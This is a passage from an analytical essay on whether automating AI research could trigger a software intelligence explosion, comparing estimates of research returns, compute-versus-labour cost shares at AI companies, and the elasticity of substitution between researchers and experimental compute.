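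The earlier one, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives most weight to the computer vision result. It adds a very rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. But close to half of the algorithm families in that research hardly improved. The median falls just above this group, so a slightly different sample could have given a far lower figure.

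Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments. They allow up to a factor of 2 for post-training improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools, and for methods that let a model think faster, since both multiply the gains from better training. They allow perhaps another factor of 2 for new capabilities, counting a capability gain as a doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. These adjustments raise their range to about 1 to 4. They lower it to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers could not keep running more and larger experiments. They think the true value is near the bottom of this range if progress requires large experiments, and near the top if methods that need little compute, such as better prompting, can achieve a lot.

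Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, describes a longer series of adjustments and gives a number for each.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training also improves | × 1.45 | 4 |
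| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers have no new hardware scales to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment depends on how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be as useful as doubling the effective compute used to train the model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The factor for post-training is a compromise, because faster thinking could help a lot but repeated improvements to the same underlying model may soon bring little.

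Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for the end of compute growth. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies could not run more of these even while compute was growing, because the training runs grew as well. Their reduction is much smaller than Ho and Whitfill's two thirds. It is also small given their own simulation, which attributes only half of software progress to labour. That would halve r if labour and compute had grown at the same rate.

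The factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two measurements of the same field. When hardware grows every year, researchers can look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody has yet made the easy discoveries. OpenAI avoided counting these gains by holding performance fixed, and found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9. This adjustment alone would lower the original estimate of r for computer vision from 1.4 to 0.8.

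For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden guess that software could still become about ten billion times more efficient, which is ten successive tenfold improvements. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each improvement, reaching zero after the tenth, and that three of the ten will have happened by 2030.

They then divide and multiply 1.2 by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 58 percent chance that r is above 1, which they report as about 60 percent. The result is sensitive to every step. Without the doubling for more capable models, the central value would be 0.6 and the chance 27 percent. If the end of compute growth halved r instead of reducing it by a quarter, the central value would be 0.8 and the chance 39 percent. Without the factor of 9/16, the central value would be 2.1 and the chance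 84 percent.

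## OpenAI's staff and compute: dividing the credit between two inputs

Ho and Whitfill reduce r by two thirds based on figures for one company, OpenAI, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025. The same few figures give an r of 1.3, 0.96 or 0.32, depending only on how compute is treated.

### Three answers from the same numbers

Ho and Whitfill state growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year.

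| | Log points a year | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| Software efficiency in training | 1.1 | 3-fold |

The efficiency figure is for language models in general, because OpenAI doesn't publish its own. Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency grew steadily, so the steady-growth shortcut applies.

If staff deserve all the credit, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is close to the estimates from counting papers. If compute deserves some of it, research effort grew at a weighted average of the two rates. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of 0.67, its approximate share of research spending, which leaves 0.33 for staff:

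growth of R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

This is the return to expanding staff and compute together. Multiplying it by labour's weight gives the return to expanding staff alone:

labour-only returns = 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32

All three numbers can be useful. Each doubling of OpenAI's staff came with about one and a half doublings of its compute, so 1.3 is a reasonable guide for a company that will keep expanding both in that proportion. For a company that doubles its researchers but buys no chips, the right number is 0.32, which means its software ends up about 25 percent more efficient than it would otherwise have been. The immediate speed-up also depends on λ. The pace of progress rises by 26 percent if λ is 1, but by only 10 percent if λ is 0.4, as it is for Stockfish.

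On this accounting, staff growth produced about a quarter of the software progress, and compute growth produced the rest. If staff had grown as they did but compute had stayed constant, efficiency would eventually have risen by about 31 percent a year instead of tripling every year.

The step from 0.96 to 0.32 relies on the weighted product R = L^s × K^(1 − s), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. It implies that 1 percent more labour adds s percent to research effort, however much labour the company already has. With s at a third, eight times the staff doubles research effort, and a thousand times the staff raises it tenfold. Compute is never an absolute limit, since a company that lost half its compute could make up for it with four times the staff. Functions that make it easier or harder to replace one input with the other give similar answers for small changes, but very different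 ones for a thousandfold increase in labour.

### Why spending can reveal a contribution

The weights in the calculation are elasticities. Labour's elasticity is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1 percent. Nobody can observe this elasticity directly, but a company that wants the most research for its money has to act as if it knew the value.

Suppose the elasticities are one third for labour and two thirds for compute, and that a company spends $50 million on each. If it moves $1 million from researchers to compute, it has 2 percent fewer researchers, which reduces its research effort by 0.67 percent, and 2 percent more compute, which increases it by 1.33 percent. The company gets more research for the same money, so it should keep moving money until researchers receive only a third of the budget, when moving another dollar either way would no longer increase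 research effort.

In general, let w be the wage and p the price of compute, and let M_L and M_K be the extra research effort from one more unit of each. A company that minimises its costs buys inputs until the last dollar buys the same amount of research either way:

M_L / w = M_K / p

Labour's elasticity is M_L × L / R and compute's is M_K × K / R. Combining these with the condition above gives

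(w × L) / (p × K) = labour's elasticity / compute's elasticity

so spending on the two inputs is in proportion to their elasticities. If doubling both inputs doubles R, the elasticities add up to 1 and each equals that input's cost share. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this last assumption is harmless: R is only an index, and any tendency for larger efforts to be less productive shows up in λ instead. They add that if a company doesn't minimise its costs, its cost shares still show what its managers believe about the value of each input.

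### How much of the research budget is compute?

Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.67 for compute's share is the midpoint of two calculations. The first uses OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share is 59 percent. The second counts only research staff, includes stock compensation and uses a broader definition of research, which gives about 75 percent.

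The $1 billion probably leaves out most of the relevant compute. Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures include projections for the last quarter. The documents list $3 billion for "training" compute and $1 billion for "research" compute. OpenAI spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would mean that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on the two categories together. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI divides its compute between the two categories.

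Most of the "training" money went to experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other development work, rather than to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated the cost of those final runs model by model. Its central estimate for all of them together is about $500 million, or roughly 10 percent of the $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives about $130 million using the low ends and $1.2 billion using the high ends. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, about three quarters of the total would be left for everything else.

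Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern as at OpenAI in two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, although the companies spent only $141 million and $216 million over a year. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier copy what works and spend less on experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu warn that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is smaller than their share of spending, but the cost-share rule uses only spending.

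Salaries leave out pay in shares, which is a large part of what AI researchers earn, so comparing the whole $5 billion with $700 million of salaries would overstate compute's share, at 88 percent. OpenAI's audited accounts give a better total. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that the company's research and development expense was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. If $5 billion of the 2024 total was compute, compute's share was 64 percent. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion for research and development. That is 55 percent of that year's total and probably a minimum for compute, because OpenAI was also buying from other suppliers by then.

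Here is what each of these shares implies, with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates unchanged.

| Basis for compute's share | Compute share | r | Labour-only returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to Microsoft, 2025 | 55% | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Salaries and "research" compute, 2024 | 59% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Audited total and $5 billion of compute, 2024 | 64% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Ho and Whitfill's central value | 67% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
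| Ho and Whitfill's broader calculation | 75% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Salaries without shares and $5 billion of compute, 2024 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Labour's assumed share of research spending hardly affects r, because staff and compute grew at broadly similar rates. But it changes the labour-only returns fourfold. Those returns are all well below 1, and labour would have to account for 84 percent of spending for them to reach 1. Faster software progress would raise them, but even Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain gives only 0.66 at the central share.

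Another problem is that the growth rate for compute measures growth in dollars spent. Because the price of computing has been falling, the amount of compute grew faster than spending. If the price fell by 25 percent a year, the labour-only returns would be 0.27 instead of 0.32.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method, which is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. OpenAI's research expense rose 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, or 0.9 log points. Before correcting for prices, this gives an r of 1.2 and therefore labour-only returns of about 0.4. The correction is hard to make because no existing price index suits a mix of compute, which is rapidly getting cheaper, and researchers, whose wages are not falling.

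### When the rule fails

The cost-share rule assumes a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, but AI companies often can't. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". When chips are rationed, the last dollar spent on compute is worth more than the last dollar spent on staff, so compute's cost share understates its elasticity.

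The cost of using a chip for research is then the income it could have earned elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and took in $16.3 billion from them, almost $7 for every dollar spent. An extra chip might have earned much less than this average, but probably more than its rent. If research compute was worth twice what OpenAI paid for it, its share would rise from 67 to 80 percent, and the labour-only returns would fall to 0.18.

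Fast growth can distort the split of spending between staff and compute. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and its bill for compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The split in any one year therefore reflects what managers expected when the company was much smaller. Compute's share is too low if they bought too little, and too high if they bought so much that researchers have spare chips worth less to them than they cost.

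Companies may also hoard chips or researchers. One might sign contracts for chips now to secure a supply later, or keep researchers on the payroll mainly so that a competitor can't hire them. Spending would then be too high a measure of what the chips or researchers currently contribute.

When compute gets cheaper, a company needs time to adjust its mix of inputs, and until then its cost shares don't equal its elasticities. Even after it adjusts, the shares stay the same only if the Cobb-Douglas function is right. If the elasticity of substitution isn't one, the shares change with relative prices, so the share from 2024 may not apply to 2022 or 2026.

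Accounting rules can distort labour's share by delaying the recording of billions of dollars in staff costs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic's expense for paying staff in shares rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Even the higher figure omits restricted stock units, which are shares promised to staff who stay for a certain time. Anthropic could not record their cost until it sold shares to the public. If the sale had happened on 30 June 2026, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion at once and another $23.7 billion over the next few years. Labour's share would therefore look too low before the sale and too high in the quarter of the sale.

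### Greenblatt's estimate without spending data

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, weighted the two inputs by estimating how much losing compute would slow researchers down. Drawing on guesses and some poll questions, he judged that they would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this gives compute a weight of 0.4 (the base-10 logarithm of 2.5) and labour a weight of 0.6. Ho and Whitfill's weights imply that the same cut would make researchers work 4.7 times more slowly.

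Greenblatt also thought that labour had grown less than headcount suggests. By his estimate, the number of people working on language models roughly tripled each year, but their average quality fell, so the useful workforce only doubled. After a further reduction for duplicated work, this was like having the same people work 1.6 times as fast. He put hardware growth at fourfold a year and software progress at three- to fourfold. Taking 3.5-fold for software,

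r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.5

and the labour-only returns are 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. With fourfold software progress they are 0.99. (Greenblatt first combined these numbers in a way that made an explosion look more likely, and then accepted a reader's correction, which is the version given here.) He put the chance that a software intelligence explosion is feasible at about 50 percent.

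Most of the gap between 0.9 and 0.32 comes from the weight on labour. Using Greenblatt's weight of 0.6 with OpenAI's growth rates raises the result from 0.32 to 0.64. Also using his slower labour growth raises it to 0.82, and his faster growth in hardware and software accounts for the rest. The weight is also his least certain input. If researchers would work 3 times more slowly instead of 2.5 times, the result falls from 0.9 to 0.72.

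The two estimates also measure labour in different units. Greenblatt's 0.9 is the return to making researchers faster. His units already subtract the loss from duplicated work, so doubling the number of equally good researchers counts as only a 1.6-fold increase, and the return to headcount is about 0.63. On his figures, a company that doubled its staff would make its software 55 percent more efficient, compared with 25 percent on Ho and Whitfill's.

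Greenblatt first assumed that each doubling of training efficiency provides about one doubling of AI labour, but later thought two doublings more likely, as Davidson and Houlden do. This change raises his result from 0.9 to 1.8, above the threshold of 1. The same adjustment raises the OpenAI result only to 0.64.

### What the companies still don't publish

Recent figures show both inputs still growing quickly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock-market filing. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware, it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. That is more than $1 million per employee in six months, even counting employees who do no research. Anthropic's total compute spending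 had already tripled in 2025, to $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly three times its 2025 budget. Compute therefore still seems to be growing somewhat faster than staff, which is estimated to grow two- to threefold a year.

These totals are too coarse to replace Ho and Whitfill's inputs. The available headcounts don't separate researchers from sales staff, and estimates of training compute are much less certain for models released since 2024. Stock-market filings have been the best source on compute, but Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't state how much is used for experiments.

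The $5.9 billion also includes the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, inside the company. When Claude writes code or plans an experiment, it does a researcher's work, but the accounts record the cost as compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on such AI labour. If the amount is large, a calculation like Ho and Whitfill's would now put too little weight on labour and too much on experimental compute.

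## Four AI companies, 2014 to 2024: can labour replace experimental compute?

Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1 between labour and experimental compute, which means that a company short of compute can always make up for it with enough extra researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It used yearly figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. One version of its model gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace compute, but the other gives about zero, which would mean that they can't replace it at all.

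### The constant-elasticity function

Economists usually describe such trade-offs with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = [s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight of labour is s, as before. The new parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function approaches the weighted product that Ho and Whitfill used. If ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so research could continue with only one of them. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a fixed amount of compute caps research effort however much labour the company adds.

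For example, let L and K both equal 1 today, with equal weights and ρ = −0.2. With ten times the labour, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and raising this to the power of −5 gives 2.8 times today's research effort. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero and research effort reaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's level. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

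| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top three rows hardly differ for a tenfold increase in labour. It is therefore hard to tell a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling using data from a period when the mix of inputs changed only moderately.

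The ceiling also depends on how much each input contributes at the start. At ρ = −0.2, it is 7.4 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 on compute and 98 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.4. These are ceilings on research effort, and they apply to the pace of progress only if the parallelisation exponent (λ) is 1. At Stockfish's λ of 0.39, 32 times the effort makes progress about four times as fast.

### When an explosion is possible

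Whitfill and Wu suppose a company has an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. The company's chips stay the same, so better software lets it run more copies of the system but doesn't give it more experimental compute. Whether progress explodes then depends on σ.

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1. Labour eventually does nearly all the work, so compute drops out of the condition.
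- If σ equals 1, the labour-only returns (s × r) must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, the difficulty exponent (β) must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of humans would then make faster and faster progress. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if σ is below 1.

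These conditions describe how the equation behaves as growth continues without limit. When σ is below 1, progress can still accelerate for some time, as long as r times labour's current elasticity is above 1, but that elasticity falls as labour becomes abundant. Suppose the elasticity starts at 0.5 and r is 4, a high value. If ρ = −0.2, progress accelerates until AI labour has grown about 240-fold. If ρ = −0.4, it accelerates only until labour has grown 16-fold.

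Some models do not address whether labour can replace compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how far AI can take over the thinking in AI research. It mentions that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves that possibility to future work.

### How prices reveal σ

For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function implies

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

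where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. At σ = 0, the company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher and simply saves money. At σ = 1, it buys ten times as much compute per researcher, so the split of its spending stays the same. At σ = 2.58, it buys about 380 times as much, and compute takes up a much larger share of its budget.

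To estimate the slope, Whitfill and Wu needed staff numbers, wages, compute prices and research compute for each company and year. They covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (These ranges add up to 25 company-years, although the regressions have 27 observations.)

Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They calculated average wages from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. For the other years and companies they used job advertisements, news reports and salary websites, and assumed that salary is 40 percent of total pay. For the price of compute, they divided the rent for the chips that each company probably used by the number of calculations those chips can do.

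Research compute was the hardest variable to find data on. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. To get training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for each company's models in a given year, repeating the previous year's figure if there was no major release. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

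The regressions include a separate constant for each company, so the estimates rely on changes within companies, not on differences between companies such as DeepMind and DeepSeek.

### Two answers

The equation above treats a unit of research compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's largest model. But an experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a model that takes a million times more compute to train. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near frontier size that a company can afford:

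E = x × (research compute / training compute)

If the two amounts of compute are equal, the company can repeat its largest training run once. The factor x allows for smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. In the regression, this version adds the logarithm of training compute as a control.

The table gives the estimates of σ from both versions. The first number in brackets is the ordinary standard error, and the second, where given, also allows for errors in the data.

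| | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

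A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero. Even with the larger standard errors, the approximate 95 percent intervals for the main estimates are 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, so chance alone doesn't explain the contradiction. Guesswork about wages probably doesn't either, because the wage data are best for DeepMind, and its pair of results is much the same.

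One of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, which adjusts the price of compute, gives a qualitatively different result, although they describe all the checks as similar. It treats better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. This lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 in their own conditions, although 1 is still within the margin of error. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's research effort.

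### Why one change reverses the result

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this decade, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout. If compute is treated as the input alongside labour, companies bought much more of it as it became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If the input is instead near-frontier experiments, companies kept spending more on them even as each one became more expensive, apparently because labour couldn't replace them.

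Here is an example with invented numbers. Compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's staff grows fourfold, and its training and research compute both grow 1,000-fold. Compute per researcher has risen 250-fold in response to a tenfold change in price, which gives a σ of 2.4. But the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, so the number per researcher has fallen by a factor of four. Each experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher, which gives a σ of 0.3.

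Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute grew as fast as training compute, and both results depend on this. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company has enough compute to run never changes in their data, so they warn that the experiments version could be badly wrong. If research compute had instead grown only 100-fold in this example, the two values would be 1.4 and 0.8, which are much closer together.

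Their one argument for the experiments version is that adding training compute as a control completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if the compute version were correct. But their research compute is just training compute divided by three, so any error in the training figures also appears in compute per researcher. If Epoch AI's database lacks a large model that DeepMind trained in some year, both variables are too low for that year. The regression then shows a close relationship between them and a weaker effect of prices, which lowers the estimated σ even if the compute version is correct. For the same reason, the fit of the experiments version is little evidence in its favour, even though it accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

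### Other problems with the panel

The ratio of one to three is doubtful. It comes from OpenAI's accounting categories, in which "training" includes much more than the final runs, as Epoch AI found, but Whitfill and Wu's training figures cover only released models. By their method, OpenAI would have spent roughly $30 million on research compute in 2023 and 2024 combined, whereas it recorded $1 billion for 2024 alone.

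An error of this kind biases the estimates only if it changes over time, because the constant for each company absorbs any error that is the same every year. It would change if experiments had become a larger or smaller part of the work, and nobody has published the figures needed to check this. Headcounts have the same weakness. If the share of sales and support staff rose after ChatGPT came out, the data understate the growth in research compute per researcher.

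The compute version may also overestimate σ because it doesn't separate changes in technology from responses to prices. During this decade, AI companies learned that larger models trained on more data work better, which would have led them to buy more compute per researcher even at constant prices. Because compute also got cheaper almost every year, the regression attributes these purchases to the price. The drop from 2.58 to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 would be expected if this bias came mainly from the earlier years, but the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out values well below 1.

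Whitfill and Wu tried to reduce this problem by using the local wage for skilled workers as an instrument, since it affects what a company has to pay researchers but presumably not how AI research works. This hardly changed the results. However, local wages rose over the same years in which compute became cheaper, so the instrument may predict relative prices partly because of the shared time trend. In the experiments version, the instrument is also slightly weak, with an F-statistic of 9.9, just below the usual minimum of 10.

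Like the cost-share rule, the method is less reliable when companies grow too quickly to keep the best mix of inputs. Large chip buyers may also have got discounts. The panel treats all labour as alike, so it can't show whether faster or more talented researchers would need less compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They add that it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute, the point on which the two versions differ.

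### Evidence from other industries

The dispute over compute bottlenecks began before anyone had estimated σ for AI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely because research needs experimental data as well as thinking. It cites the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and argues that if σ were similar for AI research, the explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's later work, but notes that these figures are for traditional capital, not AI.

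Epoch AI also points out that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as Epoch AI concedes, doesn't show whether labour could replace them. It further argues that programming libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the work in research without dramatically speeding up progress. It wrote this before the AI companies reported on their own automated research in 2026. Epoch AI considers all this evidence weak and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

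Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, replies that the figures from other industries are too low for AI research. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15. If labour and compute have equal weights, this range implies that unlimited labour would speed up progress between twofold and 100-fold. Davidson thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible and even 30-fold seems low. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, come up with better ideas and optimise every part of the software, and most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1.

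This conclusion rests largely on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, of how fast progress could become, which is roughly what the function is supposed to estimate. Someone who expects a fivefold limit can work backwards in the same way and get a ρ of −0.43.

Davidson has two other arguments that don't depend on guessing the limit. The first is that studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because people need time to reorganise production around a plentiful input, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. The second is that most economic data come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase means extrapolating far beyond them. But that extrapolation could be wrong in either direction, and the same doubt applies equally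 to Davidson's own range.

Economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. At ρ = −0.4, that improvement alone would slightly exceed the ceiling of 5.7.

Finally, Forethought questions whether a function in which the scarcest input limits output suits AI research. Developers may be able to improve AI in several ways, such as better tools for existing models or better training data. If just one of these works without large experiments, a shortage of compute may not limit progress.

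Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He expects bottlenecks to matter mainly in the later stages, since values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results at first. But the results soon diverge. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort is 10 times today's level at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0.

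### One slow researcher

In a comment on the forum copy of Davidson's note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt objected to the function itself. He imagined a world with today's computers in which only one person, Bob, works on AI, and Bob thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary AI company employee. Someone in that world could use the same function, with ρ at −0.4, to argue that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob. That conclusion is absurd, because today's companies already progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

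Davidson answered that equal weights would be wrong in Bob's world, because Bob could not use the computers he already had and would gain almost nothing from more. He argued that equal weights are reasonable today because companies spend heavily on both researchers and chips, so neither input can be a severe bottleneck.

The arithmetic supports this answer. Suppose Bob provides a ten-thousandth of today's labour, and labour and compute are in balance today. At ρ = −0.4, today's companies achieve about 1,900 times Bob's research effort, and with unlimited labour they would achieve 5.7 times as much as they do now.

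The function is therefore consistent, but it implies the odd coincidence that extra labour is very valuable up to roughly the number and talent of today's researchers, and then its value drops off. Greenblatt imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees are aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He argues that if this company would be ten times slower than OpenAI, then a company whose staff were all as good as OpenAI's best and thought ten times faster should be at least ten times faster than OpenAI. The function does not allow a speed-up that large at ρ = −0.4.

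He also argues from history that compute and labour are not strong complements. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour grew at most 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck and companies should have lost interest in buying more compute. Compute did get much cheaper, so we would expect some shift towards it whatever σ is. But if σ were 0.71 and compute had become 1,000 times cheaper relative to researchers, spending on compute relative to salaries should have fallen by a factor of seven, and it seems to have risen. Davidson found this persuasive and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2, if compute is the right input.

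### Are near-frontier experiments the real input?

Greenblatt's historical argument is much weaker if the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments. Davidson guessed that this number had stayed about the same or fallen slightly over the decade, while labour grew perhaps tenfold after adjusting for quality and duplicated work. At ρ = −0.4, tenfold growth in labour lowers its elasticity from 0.5 to 0.28, so extra researchers would still be useful. Rising spending on compute also makes sense on this view, since companies have to spend more to run the same number of experiments on larger models.

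Davidson's note had already argued against this view. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer experiments of that size than ten years ago. Yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, at which extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because labour was growing. The number of experiments each leading company can run, relative to the size of its largest model, may also not have fallen. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size if it spends half as much on them as on the model.

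The minimum size of a reliable experiment is therefore critical. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant x changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. But AI systems might be better than human researchers at predicting from small runs what will work in large ones. Labour would then increase x and so replace compute indirectly, even if near-frontier experiments were essential. Evidence on which past innovations worked only at large scale is relevant, because small experiments could not have revealed their value.

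### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Whitfill and Wu's conditions assume that better software gives a company more AI researchers but no more experiments. Davidson disputes this, arguing that if an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles both inputs, and therefore research effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion becomes that r is above 1.

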